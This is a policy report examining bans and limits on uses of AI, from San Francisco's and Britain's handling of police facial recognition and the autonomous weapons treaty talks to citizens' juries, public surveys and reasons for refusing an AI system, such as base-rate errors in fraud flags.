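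Other states have set different limits. In June 2025, slightly before Illinois acted, Nevada prohibited companies from claiming that an AI system can provide mental health care and stopped public schools from using AI to do a counsellor's job. Two Californian laws that took effect in January 2026 are less restrictive. One bars developers from implying that a chatbot is a licensed health professional, and the other requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Utah allows mental health chatbots if companies disclose that the chatbots are AI and protect users' data.

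### San Francisco and the council vote

In May 2019 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted eight to one to ban city departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. San Francisco was the first large American city to do this, and more than a dozen others followed. The ordinance also bans departments from using results from someone else's system. It does not apply to private businesses or federal agencies, such as those that run airport security.

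Under the same ordinance, a department that wants other new surveillance technology has to publish a report on its likely effects and propose a policy for using it, which the supervisors then vote on in public. The American Civil Liberties Union has promoted laws of this kind since 2016, and around two dozen cities and counties have adopted one. These laws are a form of case-by-case approval in which elected politicians decide instead of experts.

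San Francisco's facial recognition ban is still in force, but officers have got around it. The Washington Post found in 2024 that they had asked other police forces to run at least five searches for them since 2019. A police spokesman said the requests broke the ordinance, but the city had not penalised the department. Voters have also weakened the supervisors' control over other surveillance tools. Police used to need the supervisors' approval before they could use a new surveillance technology. Under Proposition E, which passed in March 2024, they can use one for a year before submitting a policy, and can continue afterwards unless the supervisors vote to reject the policy.

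Some legislators have reversed their bans on facial recognition. Virginia in effect prohibited local police from using it in 2021 and allowed it again, with conditions, in 2022. New Orleans banned it in December 2020, but in July 2022, with violent crime rising, the city council let police use it to identify suspects in violent crimes. The new rules still barred live scanning of crowds. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that officers had nonetheless been receiving live alerts since 2023 from a private network of more than 200 cameras. The police chief had paused the alerts by the time the report appeared.

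In 2019 California's legislature prohibited facial recognition in police body cameras for three years. A bill to extend the ban failed in 2022, and the ban expired on 1 January 2023 without anyone having to show that the technology had improved or that the original concerns were wrong. The end date of the British moratorium on genetic tests did not force anyone to examine the evidence either.

Researchers have mostly compared the wording of the surveillance ordinances, and there is no complete count of how councils vote under them. Outright refusals seem to be rare. In August 2023 the San Diego city council approved about 500 streetlight cameras with number plate readers against the unanimous advice of its own privacy board. But councils can refuse when enough people object. San Francisco's supervisors voted in November 2022 to let police use remote-controlled robots to kill in extreme situations,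 and reversed the decision a week later after protests. In 2025 Austin ended its number plate reader programme when it became clear that the council would not extend it.

Council votes may restrain police even when councils approve most requests. Police may decide not to request a technology that they expect the council to reject, and the approval rate doesn't include requests they never make. They may also accept limits on a tool to get it approved. But the votes have less effect when a department has already bought the equipment or got used to it, because councillors must then take something away from the police.

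### Britain, where use came first

London's Metropolitan Police first tried live facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016 and began using it in ordinary operations in February 2020. Cameras scan the faces of people walking past, and software turns each face into a set of numbers and compares them with the numbers for people on a watchlist. If two faces are similar enough, the software alerts a nearby officer, who decides whether to stop the person. Parliament has never passed a law specifically allowing police to use live facial recognition.

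The Met used live facial recognition three times in 2020 and 231 times in 2025, according to *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026). Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, wants the police to stop using the technology, but many of her figures come from the police. In January 2023, the council of Newham, a borough in east London, voted to ask the police not to use it there. The Met had used it in Newham 31 more times by the time Garbett published her report. The mayor of London told Garbett that deployments are an operational decision for the police, not for him or his office. Unlike San Francisco's supervisors, who could refuse the technology, Newham's councillors could only object. San Francisco's officials were in the same position when California allowed driverless taxis.

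British courts have examined the rules for using live facial recognition more closely than the technology itself. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police because officers had too much freedom to choose whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The Metropolitan Police revised its policy in September 2024 and now allows live facial recognition in crime hotspots, in places where missing people are likely to be, in protective security operations, and where intelligence suggests that a particular person will appear.

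Two people challenged that policy. Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, was walking near London Bridge in February 2024 when the system matched him to his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. The other claimant, Silkie Carlo, directs the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch. The High Court ruled against both in April 2026, finding that the policy set clear enough limits on officers' discretion, according to the summary in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026).

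The court ruled narrowly and did not decide whether police should use live facial recognition at all, because nobody asked it to. Thompson and Carlo did not argue that the technology is unlawful in principle, that the policy is disproportionate or that it breaches the police's equality duty. The judges said they were not concerned with the technology's merits, and refused to admit expert reports on its reach and effectiveness. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, considers that the narrow framing of the claim left significant questions unanswered.

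Politicians soon treated the judgment as broader than it was. In July 2026 the London Assembly voted 14 to 3 to support the continued use of live facial recognition. Its motion, *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), welcomed the court's "confirmation" that the policy "complies with human rights law". The court had rejected the particular human rights arguments before it, but nobody had asked it to weigh the benefits of scanning millions of people against the intrusion on their privacy.

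Between December 2025 and February 2026, the government had meanwhile consulted the public on a new law. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) lists the main issues as which technologies the law should cover, who should be able to use them and when, and what safeguards should apply. Respondents could object to the whole idea, but the questions, like the Cardiff jury's, were mostly about the conditions for using the technology. In November 2026 ministers announced they would legislate. Police will be allowed to use facial recognition only where they believe wanted people could be present, and independent testers will check the software for bias. A new watchdog will be able to ask a court to stop a force from using the technology, but only in extreme cases (Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026)).

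William Webster, the government's independent Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans. But one of the open questions he listed in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) was who will determine the "efficacy and acceptability" of each application. Until ministers answer that, the law will set rules for police conduct but won't specify who can refuse them a new use.

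The police are expanding their use of facial recognition before the bill is passed, and ministers had still not put it before Parliament in mid-November. The government has already spent £11 million on tripling the number of camera vans. In June the Met planned to install fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year (SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026)). On 20 November, Big Brother Watch (2026) objected to a new trial in which 100 Met officers can scan people's faces with handheld devices. By the time Parliament votes, it will be considering whether to take away tools that thousands of officers use. The law could have come first, since a London Assembly committee asked the mayor in 2018 to consider suspending the trials until there was a clear legal framework.

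### Checking both sides' figures

The Assembly's motion also claimed that more than three million faces passed the Met's cameras in 2025, with only 12 false alerts and no false arrests. The police data support this. POST, the British Parliament's science office, reports that the Met's system produced 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were correct, and that the alerts led to 962 arrests. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* adds that police arrested nobody because of the ten false alerts and did not stop four of the people flagged. Thompson's case falls outside both periods, but it shows that a false alert can do harm without an arrest.

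The campaign group Big Brother Watch calculated that 85% of the Met's matches since 2016 had been false, or 150 out of 175. That figure fairly described the early trials, but it is wrong as a current error rate. The Met now produces almost twelve times as many alerts in a year, and about 0.5% of them are false.

The better criticism is about the correct alerts. According to Garbett, the Met arrested 1,130 people through live facial recognition in 2025 and stopped another 925 without taking further action. There were only 12 false alerts, so the system must have correctly identified nearly all of those 925. Many people on a watchlist are not wanted for arrest. Some are registered sex offenders or under court orders, and officers stop them to check that they are complying. Some of these checks may be worthwhile, but the accuracy figures only show that the person stopped is usually the person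 on the list.

Eight of the ten people falsely flagged in 2024–25 were Black. The Met replied that the sample was very small and that the imbalance was not statistically significant. About 14% of Londoners are Black, so false alerts falling on Londoners at random would almost never produce this result. The cameras were more often in areas with fewer white residents than average, so more than 14% of the people passing them were probably Black. But even if half of them were, chance would produce eight or more out of ten only about once in 18 times. Who was on the watchlists could also explain some of the imbalance, because software is more likely to confuse people who look alike. The Met may therefore be right that ten cases cannot prove the software biased.

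Claims about crime are harder to check. The Met fixed cameras to lampposts in Croydon, in south London, from October 2025 to March 2026. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports 173 arrests in 24 operations and a 10.5% fall in crime compared with the same months a year earlier. More than 470,000 people walked past, or about 2,700 for each arrest. Crime can fall for many reasons, and a comparison with the previous year cannot show whether the cameras caused the fall. A trial by London's rail police cost £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, but produced one false match and no direct arrests, according to Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*.

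Nobody outside the Met can work out whether live facial recognition is good value. When Garbett asked what deployments cost, the mayor answered that the police do not collect specific costs because they use the cameras as part of wider operations. Scanning three million faces to find about a thousand people to arrest is a kind of screening, and the UK National Screening Committee would never recommend a screening programme without cost figures.

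### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Countries have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons within a year. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The talks collapsed on 21 November after an all-night session failed to overcome Russia's objections (Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), citing the Guardian).

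The conference gave a group of government experts two more years to draft an international instrument, but no treaty mandate. The parties will decide only afterwards whether the instrument should be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, defended this as a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate. The experts' new mandate has an end date and a task, which is more than British insurers' moratorium had. But there is no halt in the meantime, so governments that want to build autonomous weapons lose nothing by letting the talks continue.

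Russia opposed a treaty mandate, arguing that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, which, like any others, must be used in ways that distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid disproportionate harm. The United States opposed it because it preferred voluntary rules. A government can also reasonably fear that its rivals would sign a ban and cheat, because an autonomous weapon may differ from a remotely controlled one only in its software. Supporters of a treaty reply that the people who wrote the laws of war assumed a person would make the judgement and could answer for it, and did not have automated targeting in mind.

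Deciding which weapons a ban should cover is also difficult. Some ships already carry guns that automatically detect and shoot down incoming missiles, because a human would be too slow, and few people want to forbid them. The Red Cross has therefore proposed banning only autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot adequately predict, and restricting the rest. This is closer to Article 5 of the AI Act than to San Francisco's complete ban.

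In 1995 the parties to the same convention banned lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, before anyone had used them widely. The definition was narrow, and few armed forces thought they needed such lasers. Autonomous weapons are a much broader category, and many governments expect them to be important in future wars.

Supporters could negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons elsewhere without anyone's permission, as governments did with anti-personnel landmines in 1997. But Russia and the United States never joined the landmine treaty and would probably stay out of this one. The landmine ban also weakened in 2025, when Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania decided to leave it because they feared Russia. At present, most limits on autonomous weapons are ones that governments set for themselves or that suppliers such as Anthropic include in their terms.

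### A duty to consider a ban

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Britain, the United States and the EU were among the first to sign. Under Article 16, each country that joins "shall assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

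This duty is unusual because it requires governments to consider bans as well as safeguards. But each government decides which uses are incompatible, and it can meet the duty by concluding that no ban is necessary. The convention does not say who should make the assessment or whether the public may see it. It also excludes national defence, so it cannot help with autonomous weapons. The duty would be more useful if a country gave it to a named body that had to publish its reasons, as the screening committee does.

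Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator in September 2026, after ten evidence sessions. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), its report, argues that the most dangerous uses "should be banned" and that the others need regulation according to risk. Its examples of threats to rights include sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and facial recognition in public places. The committee also wants developers to bear more of the responsibility, because they can often pass liability on to deployers who know less about the system.

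In Britain, the case for bans has come from a committee that can advise the government but cannot make it legislate. The Home Office's plans two months later would strengthen the rules on police facial recognition while expanding its use. The Home Office is the department that would propose a law on the subject, and it is also paying for more cameras.

### Where the lines gave way

| Case | How the line is drawn | Who can waive it | What has weakened it | Position in December 2026 |
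|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, live facial recognition by police | By practice, with listed exceptions | A national law, then a court or independent authority for each use | Governments' insistence on exceptions; recorded footage falls outside the ban | In force, with little known about enforcement |
| Illinois, AI therapy | By whether a service counts as therapy | Nobody, without a new law | Companies can rename products; general chatbots carry on | In force |
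| San Francisco, facial recognition | By technology and user | The supervisors, by changing the ordinance | Officers asked other forces to search for them | In force |
| Britain, live facial recognition | By police policy, with no ban | Senior police officers authorise each deployment | Police expanded its use before Parliament considered it | Government plans a law |
| Autonomous weapons | No agreed line | Not applicable | Any party to the convention can block a treaty | Talks continue until 2028 |

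San Francisco's rule is the simplest to check, because an officer who uses facial recognition at all has broken it. In Illinois and under much of Article 5, someone first has to judge whether a conversation was therapy or whether a prediction relied solely on profiling. But someone still has to enforce a simple rule. San Francisco's police broke theirs without penalty, and in New Orleans it took journalists to reveal that officers were receiving live alerts.

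The EU has the best arrangement for exceptions, at least on paper, because police who want to scan a crowd must persuade someone outside the force. In London, a superintendent can authorise their own force's deployment. The High Court was satisfied that this prevents arbitrary decisions by individual officers, but the force as a whole can still use the technology more and more while meeting the policy each time.

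Legislators can ban a technology that people already use if it has few influential defenders. Apps that undress people in photographs were already common when the EU banned them, and the ban passed within months because hardly anyone with influence would defend them. Existing use may still make a ban harder. Blinding lasers were banned before they came into use, whereas the British government is reluctant to remove cameras that police already rely on. Police facial recognition also has influential defenders who can point to real arrests. Legislators have to keep a ban on it in place through each rise in crime, and in Virginia and New Orleans the bans lasted less than two years.

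## What have citizens' panels said about using AI?

Governments have mostly expanded or banned uses of AI without consulting a citizens' panel. Researchers and charities have convened such panels since 2018, and nearly all of the panels have supported using AI under certain conditions. Surveys suggest much of the public agrees, but they also find specific uses that most people do not accept, and panels have seldom identified such uses.

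### The Australian jury

In 2023 researchers at the University of Wollongong asked a jury of 30 Australians "under which circumstances, if any," the country's health services should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. The jurors could answer "none", unlike the Cardiff jurors, who had to list conditions for genetic testing.

The Sortition Foundation, which recruits members for citizens' panels, posted invitations to 6,000 randomly chosen households and received 109 eligible replies, or 1.8%. It excluded people who worked in clinical jobs or on AI. An algorithm then selected jurors at random so that the jury reflected the population's mix of gender, age, ancestry, education and place of residence. Each juror received A$1,015.

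The jury lasted 18 days, 15 online and three in Sydney (Carter, Aquino and colleagues, 2024, *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?*). Jurors watched four short talks by experts on what AI is, how doctors screen for disease now, and the benefits and harms of AI. They questioned the speakers and then wrote recommendations in their own words. Two jurors fell ill, so 28 took part in the final deliberations. A recommendation needed 24 votes to pass.

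The jurors passed 15 recommendations, 13 of them unanimously. They wanted a national charter for AI in health care, an independent body to manage it, and compulsory reporting of how systems perform. They said an AI system should be approved only if it does at least as well as current practice. The UK National Screening Committee requires the same of AI in breast screening. The jurors did not favour prohibition, and called access to AI in health care "the universal right of all Australians".

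The jurors also wanted patients to be able to decline AI. This would protect a patient who distrusts it. But they worried too that doctors who rely on AI may lose their skills, and only a rule for the whole health service could prevent that.

The talks and four case studies presented to the jurors were about screening and diagnosis, but the jurors made recommendations about AI in health care generally, and the lead facilitator chose to support them in this. The jury was part of a research project, and no health authority had promised to act on its recommendations. In the invitation, the organisers said only that they would share the recommendations with decision-makers.

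### The Irish jury

IPPOSI, an Irish organisation that brings together patient groups, scientists and industry, convened a jury on AI in health care from September to December 2024. It advertised for jurors instead of writing to random households. *IPPOSI Citizens’ Jury on AI in Healthcare* (Saintraint, 2025) reports that more than 500 people expressed interest and 371 completed a detailed application. An independent process then selected 24 of them at random to match the census.

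The jurors heard experts in six online sessions and met for a weekend in November to draft their proposals. They voted on each one by choosing "love it", "like it", "live with it", "lament it" or "loathe it". A proposal passed if at least 80% chose "live with it" or better.

The jurors published 25 recommendations in February 2025, including a statutory regulator for AI in health care, a national strategy by 2026 and human oversight. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) quotes their central belief that AI "should always work alongside humans". The jury also produced a minority report, according to iheed's *Shaping the Future of AI in Healthcare* (2025), an article by a company that employs one of the jurors. The jurors wrote to two ministers in February to ask for a meeting, and the government had not responded at that point.

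### British panels before 2025

The Royal Society of Arts, a British charity, ran one of the earliest panels in 2018, in partnership with the AI company DeepMind. Over four days, 29 people from England and Wales considered under what conditions, "if any", organisations should use automated systems to make decisions. In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, brought together 50 people from Bristol and Manchester as the Citizens' Biometrics Council. They spent 60 hours over nine months discussing "what is or isn't OK" in the use of biometric technologies such as facial recognition. According to Carter and colleagues' summary, the two panels made similar recommendations. Both wanted to prevent bias and asked for clear responsibility, independent evaluation and a chance for people to withhold consent.

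Britain has not built the framework they asked for. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights still found the law on AI "patchy and confused", with no single body coordinating regulation. A legal review commissioned by the Ada Lovelace Institute recommended in 2022 that police suspend their use of live facial recognition until there was a law on it. Police expanded its use instead, and ministers did not announce legislation until November 2026.

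Two juries on a narrower question had more influence. In 2019, 18 people in Manchester and another 18 in Coventry considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this made the systems less accurate. They weren't asked whether organisations should use the systems at all. The jurors put accuracy first only in the health scenarios, and gave explanations at least as much weight in others, such as recruitment. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, helped commission the juries and drew on their findings in its 2020 guidance on explaining AI decisions. It could do so easily because it was already writing the guidance.

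### A workshop with the option "do not deploy"

A recent British workshop on police AI came closer to deciding whether each use of AI should go ahead. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) describes how 30 people spent a day judging 13 uses. Fifteen were police, 11 represented communities and four were academics. The organisers invited them mainly through the networks of the Police Race Action Plan, a national programme to reduce racial disparities in policing, rather than drawing them by lot.

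They worked in mixed groups and rated each use as low risk, medium risk or unacceptable. "Medium risk" meant that police should deploy the system only in a specific context and with rigorous checks, and "unacceptable" meant "do not deploy". The table shows how many groups chose each rating for eight of the uses. Some groups ran out of time or left the rating blank.

| Use of AI by police | Low risk | Medium risk | Unacceptable |
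|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether a person will reoffend | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Advising whether to continue an investigation | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Predicting who will become a victim | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Transcribing or translating calls and interviews | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Live facial recognition | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Mapping crime hotspots | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Answering the public's questions | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Analysing public posts for community sentiment | 4 | 1 | 0 |

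Predicting reoffending was the only use that was unacceptable to every group that rated it, and only one other use was unacceptable to a majority. Jorgensen and colleagues count three uses as rejected outright, which is more than the ratings support.

The participants objected to predicting reoffending at all. The best prediction tools are right nearly 70% of the time, and most estimate whether someone will be arrested again rather than whether they will reoffend. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same behaviour, the predictions will reflect that, and one group wrote that "bias issues are still baked into this". Participants also doubted that a prediction would prevent any crime. They suggested asking what would help a person not to reoffend, such as housing or a job.

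They were more willing to accept live facial recognition, provided police used it only against "high-harm crime", checked it for bias and were open about the watchlist. In March 2026, after the workshop, Essex Police paused its use of the technology because a commissioned study had found that it performed significantly differently for Black people.

The workshop shows that people who are generally open to police use of AI, half of whom work in policing, will reject a use when they consider each one separately and the form lets them say no. It cannot show what the British public thinks, and the organisers did not intend it to.

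Other recent exercises have been open meetings or gatherings of interested groups. The Peel Police Service Board, which oversees a police force in Ontario, held three public sessions on police AI in autumn 2025. In spring 2026, 99 people at a one-day "stakeholder assembly" in Edinburgh made proposals on skills, infrastructure, health data and democratic oversight, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. California invited every resident to comment online from May 2026. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists rules for "where and how" AI can be used safely among the three most popular themes. The word "where" suggests that some Californians want limits on which fields use AI, but the people who commented chose to take part, so their views may not be typical of the state.

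### What surveys find

Surveys reach far more people than panels, but respondents answer without hearing evidence. CENTRIC, a research centre that helps police forces use AI accountably, ran the largest survey on police AI in Britain. Its *Citizen Consultation on the Police Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) surveyed 10,114 people aged 14 and over online between April and June 2025. About 61% supported police use of AI and 19% opposed it.

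Support varied greatly across the 32 specific uses that CENTRIC described. About 62% accepted AI that identifies people who sexually exploit children, but only 29% accepted automated decisions about suspects and prisoners, and 27% accepted AI that answers emergency calls. While 55% trusted police to use AI to support their own decisions, 36% trusted AI to make decisions by itself. The headline figure of 61% for "police AI" is therefore a poor guide to support for any particular use.

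Other surveys find more resistance to AI in criminal justice. Nesta, a British innovation charity, found that people support AI in health care but oppose it in criminal justice. In a 2018 Pew survey cited in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), 56% of Americans found automated risk scores for people up for parole unacceptable, and 42% found them acceptable. The participants in the police workshop had similar doubts about predicting reoffending, even after discussing it.

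Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) studied what makes a use of AI unacceptable in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*. They surveyed 589 Americans about 100 ways of using or treating AI. Each participant saw 12, ticked whether each was risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability, and then rated its acceptability from 1 to 7. Letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons had the lowest average rating, 1.31.

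The researchers tried to predict each use's average rating from the share of people who ticked each quality. Using a model fitted to the other 99 uses, they explained 91% of the variation. For uses by organisations, seeing the use as unnatural or dishonest lowered its rating most, followed by risk and reduced accountability. Perceived benefit made no statistically significant difference after accounting for the other four qualities. If that is right, an agency that answers objections by listing benefits may not persuade many people.

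The 91% figure probably overstates how well the five qualities explain people's judgements, because someone who already dislikes a use may tick every negative quality on the list. To allow for this, the researchers averaged the ticks of people who found a use acceptable and people who did not. The five qualities then explained about 47% of the variation, which is still a lot. "Unnatural" is also vague, and calling a use unnatural may partly be another way of calling it unacceptable.

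### Is "yes, on conditions" what informed people think?

One explanation for the panels' usual answer is that people come to that view when they learn about AI. The best evidence for this comes from a deliberative poll. As *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes the method, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced material, let them talk in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again.

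*Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) reports such a poll on three uses of AI: deciding where to settle refugees, a welfare-to-work programme, and parole. After learning about these uses, participants were more supportive of AI overall. The researchers compared them with a control group, so the change is unlikely to have come from the news or the passing of time. Participants in these polls answer individually and do not have to agree on a report, which removes one source of pressure to compromise.

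But the poll cannot show whether people would have moved the same way after reading different material. James Fishkin, who invented the method, co-wrote the study. *Deliberation and AI Optimism*, by Arnesen, Tai and Serban, mentions that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has since worked with Meta to run a poll on AI in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Meta develops AI, so its part in the poll raises the same concern as the drug company's sponsorship of the Cardiff jury.

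Acceptance of AI seems to vary with what people know about it, and more knowledge does not always go with more support. In *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), a survey of 197 people about ten uses of AI, those familiar with AI ethics were less accepting than others. Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI were more accepting. Neither study shows cause and effect, because people with doubts may read about ethics and people who like AI may use it more.

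People also seem to reach conditional support without a jury's rules. Frost, Aquino and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Public Judgements on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, held eight online discussions with 47 Australians in June 2022. Nobody had to vote on a joint verdict, but participants tended to move towards "somewhat support", whether they had started out keener or more opposed. They liked AI as a source of information but rejected it as a decision-maker or a replacement for seeing a doctor. The participants were unusually well educated, as 89% had a degree.

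### Are the people who take part different?

No eligible person volunteered from more than 98% of the households invited to the Australian jury. Carter and colleagues accept that those who replied may have been more civic-minded and more interested in the subject than other Australians. As in Dresden, matching the jurors to the population by age or education does not correct for this. The Irish jury is more exposed to the problem because people had to notice an advertisement and fill in a detailed application. Larger panels have the same problem, so a global citizens' assembly like the one Landemore (2026) proposes in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* would also depend on who accepts the invitation.

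It is harder to say which way this biases the result. Someone who fears AI may be especially keen to join a jury on it, or may see no point because the decision seems already made. The organisers could find out by asking everyone they invite a few questions about AI and comparing the answers of those who volunteer with the answers of those who don't, though many who ignore the invitation would ignore the questions too. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) found that people were more willing to join a discussion that AI would help run if they saw more benefit in AI, and less willing if they saw more risk. This is only a hint, because someone who avoids a discussion run with AI's help may still want to attend one about AI.

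The surveys are some evidence against this explanation. The 10,114 people in the British survey did not have to give up a weekend, and most of them also supported police AI while wanting checks on it. But they came from an online panel, which probably left out people who avoid computers. The community representatives at the police workshop worked on racial bias and had more reason than most to be suspicious, yet their groups still accepted most uses on conditions. Police officers also sat in those groups and may have influenced them.

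### Do the questions and rules lead to it?

The words "if any" in the Australian question did less than they might have to open up whether AI should be used at all. Jurors first read about the subject in a letter headed by a different question, which asked how to use AI to look for disease and who should decide. *Supplementary methods and results* (Carter, Aquino and Carolan, 2024) reproduces the letter, which warned of errors and of health workers forgetting their skills but described the decisions ahead as being about "how" to use the systems. In Ireland, The Wheel's *IPPOSI launches call for jurors to join its third Citizens’ Jury* described the subject as "increasing the use of AI in healthcare". People who volunteer after reading such an invitation may reasonably think their task is to help introduce AI safely.

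The Australian jury had a better balance of witnesses than the one in Cardiff, where no witness opposed genetic testing. One speaker covered AI's benefits and another its harms, and all four experts reviewed each other's talks in draft. But all four also co-wrote the study, and a speaker can explain a technology's risks without arguing against its use. What jurors hear can matter a good deal, because many people don't have firm opinions on AI. At a workshop in Taiwan, 53% of participants changed their position on whether AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data, according to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025).

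The voting rules also favoured setting conditions on AI's use. In both the Australian and the Irish jury, five objectors were enough to block a recommendation. If 23 of the 28 Australians had wanted to keep AI out of mental health diagnosis, their proposal would still have failed. Five objectors could also have blocked a proposal to allow AI without safeguards. Proposals that nearly everyone can accept, such as training for doctors or independent oversight, pass easily. A high threshold protects minorities and makes the result look solid, but it hides how many members wanted to refuse AI, as the Royal Society's list of recommendations on genetic testing nearly did.

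The breadth of the question probably matters even more. Few people would give up every possible use of AI in health care, so a juror who objects to one use will ask for safeguards on all of it. When researchers asked about each use separately, in the police workshop and in the surveys, people rejected some uses. This comparison is not a fair test, because policing arouses more suspicion than health care and the participants were different. The Citizens' Biometrics Council is a partial counterexample, because its members were asked what "isn't OK" and could easily have listed bans, but they mostly asked for safeguards and oversight.

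Organisers could test the effect of the question by running several juries at once, with the same evidence but different questions. The Australian team ran only one, as is usual for a national jury, and some reviewers asked how far anyone could trust a single result. A second jury would have been expensive because the team had to fly people across the country and pay for their time.

The evidence fits a combination of these explanations. People's general willingness to accept AI with safeguards is probably real, because it appears in surveys and discussions as well as juries. The lack of refusals has more to do with how organisers frame the question and count the votes. Selection could be adding to both, but nobody has measured by how much.

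Conditional support for AI can also mean that people want to wait until their conditions are met. In CENTRIC's survey, 75.5% of people wanted police AI to go through a compulsory accountability process before it is deployed, and fewer than 20% thought there was enough accountability at present. These answers suggest that many supporters of police AI would hold back new systems for now, but a police force could still quote the 61% who support AI as permission to go ahead. Organisers who ask a panel for conditions should therefore also ask whether anyone may use the technology before those conditions are met.

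## What reasons justify refusing AI in a field?

The people at the British police workshop who rejected AI that predicts reoffending doubted that its predictions were accurate and that even an accurate prediction would prevent a crime. A more accurate system would address only the first doubt. An authority that refuses a use of AI should therefore give its reasons, so that people can tell whether a better system would justify reopening the decision.

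### When the system does not work

The simplest reason to refuse an AI system is that it does not do its job. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, complain that researchers and policymakers often skip the question of whether a system works and go straight to ethics. A product that fails has few benefits to weigh against its harms. Raji and colleagues sorted 283 reported failures from 2012 to 2021 by cause. In Michigan, a system called MIDAS falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. In Idaho, a team built a formula for disability assistance from only a third of its records because errors forced it to throw out the rest.

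Developers can fix many of these faults by cleaning the data, testing the system on local cases and adding a proper appeals process. The 283 cases also don't show how often AI fails, because they come from a database of incidents and controversies, and some of the systems didn't use machine learning. Some examples are out of date. Raji and colleagues cite a Google search model that, when asked what to do during a seizure, returned advice on what not to do, but language models have improved enormously since then. A refusal on this ground should usually be temporary and state what test the system has to pass, as in British breast screening.

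Raji and colleagues argue that some tasks are impossible, however good the model. Nobody can infer criminality from a face, because there is no plausible connection between the two. They consider predicting crime impossible for the more practical reason that police records show what victims reported and where officers looked, not where all crimes happened. A more powerful model trained on those records will only predict the records better. This argument is weaker for crimes that victims nearly always report, such as car theft.

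Deployers can also misjudge what a capable system is good for. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) applies the same list of failures to general-purpose AI and warns that some problems appear only in realistic use, so tests before deployment may miss them. A hospital could have good reason to refuse a chatbot that has passed every medical exam if nobody has tested it with the hospital's patients.

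### How often a flag is right

Even when a system works well by ordinary standards, most of the people it flags can be innocent. Suppose a welfare office uses one to score 100,000 claimants, 1% of whom are committing fraud. If it flags 90% of those committing fraud and 5% of the honest claimants, it flags 900 people who are committing fraud and 4,950 who are not.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
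|---|---|---|---|
| Committing fraud | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

Only 900 of the 5,850 flags, about 15%, are correct, because honest claimants far outnumber dishonest ones, as honest employees did in the polygraph example. Amsterdam's Participation Council cited a fraud rate of 3% of claimants, at which about 36% of the flags would be correct.

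In the score's defense, 15% is much better than chance. If officials picked 5,850 claimants at random, they would expect to find about 59 cases of fraud instead of 900. Whether 15% is good enough depends largely on what the office does when a claimant is flagged. Needless checks on 4,950 honest people may be tolerable if a caseworker spends ten minutes rereading each file, but if the office stops payments before investigating, those people lose their income.

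This objection weakens quickly as AI improves. If the score wrongly flagged only 1% of honest claimants, about 48% of its flags would be right, and at 0.1%, 90% would be right. Such rates are hard to prove, because an office rarely knows whether the people it never investigated were honest.

### Predicting what a person will do

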